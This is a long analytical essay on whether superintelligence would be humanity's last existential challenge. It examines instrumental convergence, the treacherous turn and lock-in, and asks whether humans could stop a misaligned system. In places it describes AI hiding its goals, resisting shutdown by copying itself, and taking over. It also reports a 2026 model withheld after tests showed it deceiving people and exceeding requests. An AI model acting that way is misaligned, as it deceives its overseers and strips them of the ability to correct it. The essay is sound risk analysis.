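# Would Superintelligence Be the Last Existential Challenge Humanity Faces?

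## What the claim says and where it comes from

Superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of AI systems, that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. Nobody has built one yet. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, calls the prospect quite possibly the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced. He adds that, whether people succeed or fail at it, "it is probably the last challenge we will ever face", a line the Oxford Martin School quoted when it announced the book.

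Bostrom starts from a comparison with animals. The fate of many species now depends more on humans than on the animals themselves, and human fate would similarly come to depend on what a superintelligence does, though humans have the advantage of making the first move. He goes a step further in claiming that this challenge would also be the *last* one, which is odd because those who meet one challenge usually face another. His sentence covers success as well as failure, and most of what is interesting and doubtful in it comes from the case of success.

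### From the last invention to the last challenge

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked on German ciphers with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected an "explosion" once people had a machine good enough to design a better one, after which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. The result could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so he thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) added that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

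The famous version came in 1965, when Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", on the condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good evidently did not assume that people would work out how to control it themselves.

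The documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage often drop the condition. They also tend to drop the opening of the paper. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the assertion that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good later lost this confidence. Barrat found a 1998 biographical note among Good's papers, written in the third person, in which Good suspects that "survival" in that opening should read "extinction". By then he thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

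Bostrom took up the phrase well before his book, writing in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) that superintelligence may be the last invention humans ever need to make. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay answering a magazine's question about what will change everything, repeats the point with "biological man" in place of "humans". He reasons there that something that outperforms people in every significant field also outperforms them at inventing, which is nearly true by definition.

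Calling something the last invention is a much weaker claim than calling it the last challenge, though. Good was describing what people would *need* to invent, and only if the machine stays under control. Bostrom's 2014 sentence requires two further assumptions, that better inventing can remove the remaining dangers and that failure leaves no second attempt. Bostrom had already made the first assumption in his 2003 paper, where he expects a superintelligence to help reduce or eliminate other threats to human survival.

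### The terms

Bostrom's 2003 definition requires a superintelligence to be far better than the most capable people at nearly everything the mind can do, including science, wisdom and social skill. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. Bostrom also excludes the scientific community because he thinks its members are too loosely connected to form one intellect. It is less clear whether a large group of cooperating AI systems would qualify, but the answer matters little. Good had already remarked that if the machines communicated closely enough, whether there was one machine or several would be a matter of definition.

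Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold than superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses "AGI" for AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, whereas superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced the notion, and *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gave it its usual wording. By "humanity" Bostrom means intelligent life that originated on Earth, so descendants who had altered themselves past recognition would still count as survivors. Extinction is only one form of existential catastrophe. Another, described in *Concepts of existential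 catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023), is an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most people who ever live are miserable. Existential risk is the chance of such an event, usually stated per year or per century. Bostrom reported in 2013 that people who had studied the matter typically put the risk at 10 to 20 percent for this century, and he warned that such figures rest heavily on subjective judgment.

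An AI is aligned when it pursues what those it serves intend, so a claim that it is aligned must specify whom it serves. A powerful AGI that obeys a handful of people is aligned with them, and they could use it to subjugate everyone else. This is the main concern discussed in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025). Bostrom raised the same concern in 2003, when he listed a superintelligence built to serve only its creators among the ways that developing superintelligence could go wrong.

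Alignment is also different from control. The legal paper *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) treats control as whether humans could contain or deactivate a system more capable than they are, and alignment as whether its goals would stay consistent with human values. Loss of control is therefore a state in which humans can no longer stop, change or replace the AI systems that shape their future. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sorts systems by both properties in a four-way table, and counts only a system that is both misaligned and out of control as catastrophic. It rates a system that is aligned but out of control as tolerable, and arguably better than a misaligned one that people still control. That judgment is easier to accept if the aligned system serves everybody.

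### Four readings of "last"

"Last" can mean at least four things here, and a fact that sinks one of them can leave the others afloat.

Most literally, the claim means that no humans are left to face another challenge. That would be false if anyone survived, even in terrible conditions. *Misalignment or misuse?* describes a takeover in which people lose control of their future but the AI keeps them alive because killing them would conflict with its goal. It would also be false if superintelligence went well, because people would live on, so Bostrom cannot have meant only this.

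A more hopeful reading is that no serious danger would remain. A single threat to survival that outlasts an aligned superintelligence would refute this reading, and Bostrom himself allows for one. His 2013 paper describes "subsequent ruination", in which humanity reaches technological maturity (the point at which nearly every technology that can be invented has been invented) with good prospects but later loses them. He thinks the probability is low, perhaps extremely low, because colonies in space would survive the loss of any one planet, few dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and superintelligent advisers would foresee dangers. Any remaining risk might come mainly from hostile outsiders such as extraterrestrials. His view therefore implies that hardly any danger would remain, which fits the "probably" in his sentence. Others would not accept even that. In his Scientific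 American review of the book, *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch found it absurd to take for granted that a superintelligence could eliminate the risks from asteroids and natural pandemics.

The claim could also mean that the dangers continue but humans no longer deal with them. Asteroids keep coming, for example, and an AI deflects them. This would be false if, after superintelligence arrives, survival still depended on a decision that people had to make themselves. Such a decision is plausible. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions to keep limiting important decisions even when superintelligent advisers are available. If humanity means all intelligent life that originated on Earth, as Bostrom himself defines it, then the AI may be part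 of humanity, and its challenges are still ours. This reading of his sentence therefore works only if "we" means biological humans.

Finally, the last challenge could be the one that settles the long-run outcome, even if other struggles follow. A later event that greatly changed the odds, such as the fall of a regime that had looked permanent, would show that the outcome had not been settled. Whether anything could be settled for that long is a large, separate question. Even if the outcome were settled, people living at the time might not be able to tell. Greaves describes a world dictatorship that powerful AI has made permanent, though only its inner circle knows this. Members of a resistance movement keep hoping, which is rational given what they know, and they face one challenge after another although the takeover has already settled the outcome.

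Only the final two readings can hold in both of Bostrom's cases. Defending the sentence with the other readings requires switching between them, so that "last" means nobody is left when things go wrong and no danger is left when they go right. Each half may then be true, but the two halves make different claims.

### Why everything hangs on success

If an existential catastrophe is permanent by definition, it can happen only once. The philosopher Toby Ord said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that after the first one "there's no way back". Tom Chivers, reviewing Ord's book *The Precipice*, concluded that nobody can learn to avoid one by trial and error.

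The part of Bostrom's sentence about failure is therefore true of every existential danger. His 2002 paper lists the ways intelligent life on Earth might suddenly end, roughly in order of probability. Badly programmed superintelligence is fourth, below nuclear war and above engineered viruses and asteroids. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone, probably three to ten kilometres across, would be humanity's last challenge just as a hostile superintelligence would.

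Superintelligence must differ from other existential threats in what happens if humanity survives it. Deflecting an asteroid does nothing about the next asteroid or about nuclear arsenals, but an aligned superintelligence is supposed to deal with both. If it would not, the claim would be true only in the trivial sense that humanity faces no more challenges once it is extinct, which applies to any fatal event.

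"Only once" needs a small qualification, because it depends on how strictly one takes "permanently". Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe by its effect on expected value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. An event then qualifies if it causes a large fraction, say 50 or 90 percent, of the loss that humanity's immediate and painless extinction would cause. In her example, a world dictatorship has a 1 percent chance of being overthrown. Suppose that a free future is worth 100 and that the dictatorship, like extinction, is worth nothing. The takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 1, a loss of 99 percent, so it counts. But if people do overthrow the dictatorship, a second existential catastrophe could follow. This exception is too small to make the failure half of the claim more than trivial.

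### The two-case argument

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject a common view among people who expect superintelligence, which is that everything depends on alignment. According to this view, people will either fail at alignment and lose power for good, or succeed and use the AI to solve all their other problems. The argument has four premises.

1. Superintelligence arrives before any other existential catastrophe. (False if, for instance, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic ruins humanity first, or if nobody ever builds superintelligence.)
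2. When it arrives, it is either misaligned or aligned. (False if there are several systems that differ, or one that serves some people faithfully and others not at all.)
3. If it is misaligned, humanity cannot correct the mistake. (False if people manage to stop, retrain or replace it in time.)
4. If it is aligned, it removes the other dangers for good. (False if one existential danger outlasts it, or if its arrival creates a new one that it cannot remove.)

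These premises imply that humanity faces no existential challenge after superintelligence. The logic holds as long as "aligned" means aligned with humanity at large, but the fourth premise becomes much harder to believe if it means aligned with a narrower group. "For good" is also demanding, because removing today's dangers is not enough if new ones can arise later.

Since Bostrom wrote "probably", the premises need only be likely enough together, and a little arithmetic shows where the weight falls. Let *s* be the chance that superintelligence comes first and *a* the chance that it is then aligned. Let *c* be the chance that a misaligned one is beyond correction, and *r* the chance that an aligned one removes the other dangers for good. Leaving mixed outcomes aside, the chance that superintelligence is the last challenge is

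*s* × [*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *c*].

If, purely for illustration, *s* is 0.9 and *c* is 1, a pessimist who gives alignment a 10 percent chance gets a probability of at least 0.81, even if an aligned system would remove no other danger. That result adds little to the pessimist's view that superintelligence will probably be fatal. An optimist who gives alignment a 90 percent chance needs *r* to be above roughly 0.51 for "probably" to be right. The more likely someone thinks alignment is, the more Bostrom's claim depends on what an aligned system could do afterwards.

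### How near superintelligence may be

Forecasts in this field have a poor record, beginning with Good's guess in 1962 that his machines would arrive in 1978. Still, progress has been quick. In early 2023 the best models did little better than random guessing on science questions that demand a lot of reasoning, and by 2025, as MacAskill and Moorhouse report, they outscored PhD-level experts. AI coding agents now play a crucial part in building AI, which Rendall and colleagues say is arguably an early stage of the feedback Good described. Forecasts still differ widely. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047, and they note that many people now expect AGI within a decade. A few say it has already arrived. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the median forecast on the forecasting platform Metaculus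 in February 2025 was that the first general AI system would arrive in mid-2030. The gap between 2047 and 2030 is partly due to different questions, since Metaculus asked only for a system that passes a particular set of cognitive and robotics tests, including a two-hour conversation in which it has to pass for human. Timing may also explain part of the gap, because the survey is more than a year older and estimates have fallen quickly in recent years. Neither milestone amounts to superintelligence, but Bostrom argued in 2009 that getting there from roughly human-level AI would probably take much less time than reaching human level.

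## Why a mistake with superintelligence might be impossible to correct

The two-case argument assumes that humanity could not correct a misaligned superintelligence. Most technologies can be corrected. People usually see the harm, stop what is causing it, repair the design and try again. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, early jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months of each other, and the airlines stopped flying them. Investigators repeatedly pressurised a fuselage in a tank of water until it cracked, which pointed to metal fatigue, and by 1958 a redesigned Comet was carrying passengers.

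Stopping a failed technology, repairing it and trying again works because enough people survive the failure to learn from it, and because the technology does nothing to keep itself in use. A misaligned superintelligence would prevent people from stopping it, so they could not repair it or try again. It could also delay people's discovery of the harm by concealing its goals until they could no longer stop it. An escaped virus may be just as hard to stop, but it does not plan around people's efforts to contain it.

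### The argument that there is only one try

The argument rests on three premises.

1. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep people from changing that goal or switching the system off.
2. A sufficiently capable system could act on that reason and win.
3. Until it is that capable, it could hide the fact that its goals are wrong.

If all three hold, people may not discover the first serious failure until it is too late to do anything about it, and they may not get another chance.

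Philosophers call the first premise instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would converge on the same means of reaching them. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, lists the means Bostrom had in mind: staying in existence, keeping one's goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, illustrates the idea with Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, whose only goal is a full cauldron. Even when the broom is 99.9 percent sure that the cauldron is full, it will use any spare resources to raise that probability. Switching the broom off might lower it, so the broom has a reason to prevent this even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving.

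Bostrom calls what the third premise describes the "treacherous turn". A weak system with bad goals does best by cooperating, because people would correct it if it misbehaved. Once it can defeat them, it has no further reason to cooperate. A hostile system that is waiting for that point would therefore behave as well in tests as a well-meaning one.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) built a longer argument around the same idea. He asks whether, by 2070, powerful AI agents will be feasible and people will have strong incentives to build them; whether aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use; whether some misaligned agents will seek power over humans; whether humanity will lose all its power as a result; and whether that loss would be an existential catastrophe. Separating the last two questions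 is useful because people might lose power and survive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the argument most strongly. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that failing on "the first really dangerous try is fatal". Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from their online supplement to the book, divides the development of AI into the periods before and after some AI or group of AIs becomes able to kill everyone or resist correction. Researchers can do all their testing in the first period, but their methods have to work in the second, when a failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

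They compare this with making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country after trying him out as the mock dictator of a town. The trial reveals little, because Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out. Researchers might try to trick a weaker AI into believing that it could take over, and then train it not to. But an AI that falls for the trick is a different system from one that sees a real opportunity. The AI that gets a real opportunity may also be a successor that the tested AI designed, with different internals. Any lesson from the tests would then depend on a theory of how minds change as they grow more capable, and nobody can test that theory on an AI that could really take over until one exists.

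Even an excellent theory can fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics passed a huge number of tests, and only small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, hinted at a problem. If scientists had staked Earth's survival on using it to send cargo to distant planets at close to the speed of light, they would have failed despite all that evidence.

### Would a misaligned system resist correction?

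Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that this shows what agents will do. He says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many AI agents would pursue power, and that they would pursue so much of it that humanity would permanently lose its own. Thorstad thinks the usual arguments show only that power is useful.

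How dangerous a misaligned AI would be depends largely on how misaligned it is. An AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is technically misaligned, but it has no obvious reason to conquer anyone. Thorstad finds the standard examples of training gone wrong too mild. One agent, rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head so that it saw none. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. He argues that these were simple systems, and that a language model trained on most of human knowledge would understand why such behaviour misses the point. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

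That last piece of evidence is weak. A hostile system waiting for a chance to act would give the same answer, and a model can explain a rule without following it. Thorstad's mathematical argument is stronger.

The best-known attempt to prove instrumental convergence is the Orbital Markov Model of 2021. In this model an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, and later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step (at least 0 and less than 1). The power of a state *s* is a measure of how well the agent could expect to do from there:

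Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*\*(*s*) is the total reward from the best possible course of action starting in *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent already has. E is the average over the sets of rewards the agent might have, weighted by their probability. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. According to the theorem, a state that offers at least the same options as another, possibly under different labels, has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states.

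Suppose the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right that offers more options, or switch itself off for good. Being off offers only one option, so under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the outcomes, the agent does better by staying on. Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the values it has. If it values being off at 3 and nothing else at more than 2, it will switch itself off. Swapping that 3 with the 1 it assigns to a corner of the right-hand room would make it go right instead, but this does not help predict what the original agent will do. Shuffling would be informative only if training produced values about as haphazardly as shuffling does.

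He also replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same theorem, most agents would then go to Dreamland. Either this solves the problem of shutting an AI down, or the number of options open to an agent is a poor guide to how it behaves.

The AI researcher Goertzel makes a similar complaint less formally in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015). Bostrom writes that a "broad spectrum" of intelligent agents would probably pursue the convergent aims, and Goertzel asks whether that means 90 percent of them or 0.01 percent, which nobody knows enough to answer. He accepts that most possible minds might be indifferent to people, but argues that people will not pick one at random, because they will build, teach and use their AI systems, and those systems will shape their successors. He thinks Bostrom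 shows that doom is possible and then writes as if it were the default.

Goertzel doubts that powerful AIs would try to preserve themselves or their goals. If several of them competed, the winners might be those willing to build successors quite unlike themselves. He may be right, but a mistake could still be impossible to correct. A system willing to change its own goals may still resist people changing them, and if competition favors the most powerful systems, humans would have no obvious way to regain control.

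These criticisms weaken the claim that AI will probably be catastrophic more than they weaken the claim that a catastrophic mistake would be permanent. The two-case argument is about what happens if superintelligence is misaligned. A superintelligence with goals bad enough to threaten humanity will already be working against people, so resisting correction is a small further step, but one whose goals are only slightly off may well accept correction. Both count as misaligned, so the more likely the milder case is, the lower the chance that a mistake would be impossible to correct.

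### Could people still stop it?

Many people find the second premise, that a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, the hardest to believe. Lawfare's review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares lists this among three questions the book leaves open, along with how hard alignment is and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

Humans do seem to have many opportunities to intervene. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collect the popular versions of this objection. The psychologist Steven Pinker says of an all-powerful doomsday computer that people should simply not build one. Blake Richards and three co-authors point out that an AI would need people to supply its electricity, chips and data centres, so it would have a reason to preserve them, at least until machines ran the entire economy. Eric Schmidt,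 the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people would not notice what was happening and turn the computers off. (He has since come to think that AI does pose an existential risk, though mainly through malicious use.)

Swoboda and colleagues combine these remarks into an argument that humans could prevent the worst outcome at each of five decisions: whether to build a superintelligence, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the economy fully, whether to give the superintelligence access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether to shut it down.

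They reply that all but the first of these checkpoints come after superintelligence exists, and that the later ones are weak. By definition, the system would be far better than people at planning, persuasion and manipulation. It could earn its own money, talk people into helping it and break into computer networks, so it would not need anyone to grant it access. It would expect an attempt to shut it down and could prepare by copying itself to many places, or by becoming so entangled with power grids and finance that switching it off would do great damage.

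This reply is persuasive partly because of how superintelligence is defined. If a superintelligence is better than people at everything relevant, it will almost automatically win, and the open question is whether any real system would have such a large advantage. Even a very intelligent AI would need electricity, and if it killed the people who run the power stations before it had robots to replace them, it would not last long. But this dependence gives a patient system a reason to wait and be useful in the meantime, and it doesn't help people detect that the system is waiting. The delay therefore helps only if people use it to find out what the system's goals are.

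Other AI systems might be a better safeguard than human vigilance. Brundage reports several early doubts that a single project could get far ahead of the rest. The economist Robin Hanson argued that innovation comes from too many places at once for one project to improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who has since become one of the best-known people warning about existential risk from AI, suggested that growing complexity might limit how far intelligence can increase. If they were right, a misaligned system would face rivals of similar ability, some of which might side with humans. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a scheme in which superintelligences police one another would also have to work the first time, since people could test it only on weaker systems. They are right that it could not be fully tested in advance, but it would fail only if the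 systems failed together or joined forces, which is a more demanding condition than one system going wrong.

The most promising checkpoint is the one before superintelligence exists, and Swoboda and colleagues agree. To use it, people would have to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and cooperate to stop anyone from building it. The precedent is discouraging. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models, but no leading laboratory joined.

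### Do small failures come first?

The other main objection is that AI improves gradually, so people will see many smaller failures before any fatal one. The computer scientist Boaz Barak defended this view in the discussion under his post *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He wrote that in reality there would be many generations of Bobs, starting with coding tasks that last a few minutes and moving on to the work of an intern, a manager, and perhaps a real mayor, with real consequences at every stage. For a catastrophe to come without warning, all the Bobs would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. An early generation would also have to care enough about what later generations could do to lie in wait on their behalf. Barak did not rule out disaster, but he expected that if it came, people would have "had many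 shots and missed them all".

Yudkowsky replied that the important difference is between failures that people can learn from and a failure that "kills the observer". He argued that however smoothly AI moves from one to the other, lessons from the first kind still have to hold for the second. Another participant agreed but pointed out that lessons often do carry over, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. That participant said someone has to show that they wouldn't carry over in this case.

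Being able to take over changes what a system stands to gain from misbehaving, whereas an ordinary change of setting, such as a move to Australia, does not. Some people have also remarked that a model can look good when developers optimise it lightly and get worse when they optimise it harder, and that developers patch individual failures without solving the underlying problem. If people train a system until they detect nothing wrong, they may have removed the bad goal, or only the signs of it that they can detect.

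On the other hand, a misaligned system might reveal itself by trying to take over before it was likely to succeed. An AI with a 10 percent chance might still try if it expected a stronger rival to reduce its chances soon. Time also helps, and a commenter on *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to the subject, estimated that three years of working with AI near the human level would make a takeover about a third as likely.

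*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, by critics at the AI company Mechanize, objects that the case made by Yudkowsky and Soares cannot be falsified. The objection has some merit, because no test on a weak system could refute a claim about strong ones. But evidence could make the claim less plausible. When Barak asked what would change his opponents' expectations, one of them asked for models that almost never fail the safety tests within their abilities, or for a complete explanation of how GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, works. The commenter admitted that even this would probably not change their overall view.

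Expert opinion has moved part of the way towards Barak's view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, published in 2026, reports that the expectation that alignment must be right the first time has been waning. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety because he thinks current methods will be enough, argues that people can fail many times and learn from it, since progress has been smooth, training is slow and new models cost too much for one to suddenly gain a decisive advantage. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40 to 50 percent down to 5 to 8 percent. Goertzel proposed in 2015 that researchers study treacherous turns in weaker systems, and they now do roughly that. They deliberately create misaligned models, called "model organisms" after the fruit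 flies and other species that biologists study, and test remedies on them.

Like Yudkowsky and Soares, several people doing this work nevertheless expect trouble when AI becomes superhuman. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because its models are not really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research, expects many methods to break down once models are far beyond people. Both sides expect to learn useful lessons from weaker systems but disagree about how much will still apply to superhuman ones. Almost all the evidence so far comes from systems that people could still overrule.

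### Correction in 2026

The clearest recent example of correction comes from OpenAI, which confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). By shelving it, OpenAI gave up a model that observers had expected to be a major improvement over the previous version, especially in working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

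The month before, OpenAI had also strengthened its monitoring, security and alignment work, and paced development according to these safeguards. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated August 18, attributes these changes to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and to early signs that a coming model might reach the company's highest category of cybersecurity risk.

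People saw a problem, stopped and tried again, even at some commercial cost. That was a better response than the failed pause of 2023 gave reason to expect. But GPT-6.1 Astra could not have prevented its own cancellation. The episode also shows that deception can appear in a leading model despite its developer's efforts, and nobody knows how much deception such tests miss. The margin for correcting mistakes may be shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that frontier models are getting harder to oversee, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) had noted the same problem in September.

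Anthropic tries to weaken the first premise by training its models to accept correction. *Claude's new constitution*, which the company published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, asks them to give general priority, when aims conflict, to not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. It explains that a model's values may be flawed without anyone having noticed. This seems sensible, because a developer who gets this one disposition right can repair mistakes in the others. But the disposition comes from the same training as the values whose flaws it is supposed to guard against. If training has gone wrong in one, it may have gone wrong in the other, and a system that only pretends to accept oversight would look the same for a while as one that does accept it.

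The earlier pessimist, who gave alignment a 10 percent chance, assumed that no failure was correctable and so gave Bostrom's claim a probability of at least 0.81. If people could correct half of the failures, that probability would be at most 0.495, which is too low to count as "probably".

But those who stop a misaligned superintelligence still have to decide whether to build another one. Suppose that they keep trying, with the same odds each time, until they either succeed or lose control for good. With *a* for the chance of alignment and *c* for the chance that a failure is uncorrectable, the chance that they eventually lose control is

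(1 − *a*) × *c* / [*a* + (1 − *a*) × *c*].

For the pessimist this is 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82, compared with 0.9 if no failure is correctable, so being able to undo half of all failures helps only a little. If the first correction taught people enough to raise the chance of alignment to 50 percent on every later attempt, the figure would drop to 0.6. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that being able to stop a failed system helps much more if people learn from the failure or decide not to try again.

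### Survivors without power

A takeover that people survive is still an existential catastrophe if it permanently ruins their prospects, though Swoboda and colleagues prefer to use "existential risk" mainly for extinction. Could the survivors face a second existential catastrophe?

People who survived a mistake with superintelligence could still die out later. The AI might stop maintaining whatever keeps them alive, or find another use for the land. Read literally, the definition of an existential catastrophe allows for two in a row, with the first destroying most of humanity's potential and the second ending humanity. The second would have very little potential left to destroy, but it would matter a great deal to the people living then.

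If human survival depended entirely on an AI, humans might still face dangers, but it is less clear that these would be *challenges*. Cattle face many dangers, but we would not normally say that they face the challenge of foot-and-mouth disease, because what happens to them depends on farmers and vets. Humans would be in a similar position. Bostrom's sentence would then be true in the sense that humans would no longer deal with the dangers they face.

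If the survivors had some chance of regaining control, perhaps because the AI broke down or its copies came into conflict, they would face a real challenge again. But then the takeover would not, strictly speaking, have been an existential catastrophe. Whether they would have that chance depends on how long an AI's goals could persist.

### Last for whom?

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, MacAskill argues that an AI that took over, disempowering or even killing humanity, would probably build a growing civilisation of its own. Anyone who thinks a takeover is bad for the long-run future must therefore believe that this civilisation would be worse than the one humans would have built, not just that some civilisation is better than none.

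He makes a similar point about human extinction in general, arguing that preventing it mostly affects *who* occupies the future. If most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation eventually. If no species did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe.

An AI civilisation would have its own problems, possibly including wars between AI systems or hostile aliens. It might also face the alignment problem that its makers failed to solve. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI's successors are likely to differ from it internally, which is a problem both for humans who studied only the original and for the original itself. An AI that wants its goals to survive has to align the next, more capable AI, and it may not be able to test its methods under the conditions that matter. If it gets this wrong,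 it could lose control much as humans did. It would have some advantages, such as a better understanding of minds like its own, but it might still fail.

If the AI counts as part of humanity, as it may on Bostrom's broad definition, superintelligence would not be humanity's last existential challenge, and his claim that it would be the last if humans failed would no longer be trivially true. Some people would not even regard AI taking over from humans as a catastrophe. Thorstad mentions the view that humanity's replacements might be wiser and more numerous than people.

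The claim that superintelligence would be the last existential challenge we face if we fail at it is easier to defend when "we" means biological humans, since even those who survive a takeover could do little about whatever comes next.

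## Whether values or regimes could be fixed for millions of years

No regime has come close to being permanent. The Aztec empire lasted about a century and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" twelve years. If that pattern holds after advanced AI arrives, people who lose power to a machine or a dictator can eventually expect a chance to regain it, and good political arrangements will decay too. If AI breaks the pattern, a single event could determine the long-run outcome.

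The most detailed argument that AI could lock in values or regimes is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that once AGI exists, people could build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

### What lock-in means

Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the long-run future locked in at a certain time if it was notably uncertain before then and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability afterwards. Human extinction is one example. Another is settlers leaving for space in many directions, after which nobody can ever coordinate them again.

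A feature of the world doesn't have to stay the same to have a lasting effect. MacAskill imagines that either the United States or China comes to dominate the world after someone builds an aligned superintelligence. The winner's government might change greatly over the centuries, but which country won could still affect how good the distant future is.

In *The Precipice*, Ord instead defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of the future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it raises the question of who is unable to change them. An AI that dislikes a change may be able to make it and still never do so. They admit that their own definition puts a rash decision to freeze somebody's current opinions in the same category as a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but has already heard most of the arguments.

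They argue that lock-in is feasible but say little about how likely it is. Perhaps almost nobody would want to build an institution whose goal they could never revise. So their argument can show that advanced AI *could* settle the long-run outcome, but Bostrom's "probably" requires a further argument that it would.

They also assume only roughly human-level AI. A regime that used such AI to entrench itself could settle the outcome before any superintelligence existed. That is a problem for the claim that superintelligence would be the last challenge, if "last" means the one that decides how things turn out.

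### Storing the values

Values change as parents pass them on to children. Writing preserves them better, but it leaves out most of what the author thought, and nobody can now work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a moral problem raised by a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues expect that AGI would let people store a whole mind and put new questions to it. The mind might be an emulation of a human brain, or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. The goal they preserve could be to keep decisions democratic, enforce a ban on certain weapons, honour a particular religion, or do whatever some group of people would have wanted.

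A stored mind is a very long string of digits, and hardware sometimes fails. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and trust the majority. Suppose an institution keeps five copies, compares them once a year and replaces any that disagree with the majority. Each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going bad in a given year, independently of the others. The majority fails only if at least three copies go bad in the same year. There are ten ways to pick three copies out of five, so the yearly chance is about

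10 × (1/10,000)³ = 1/100,000,000,000,

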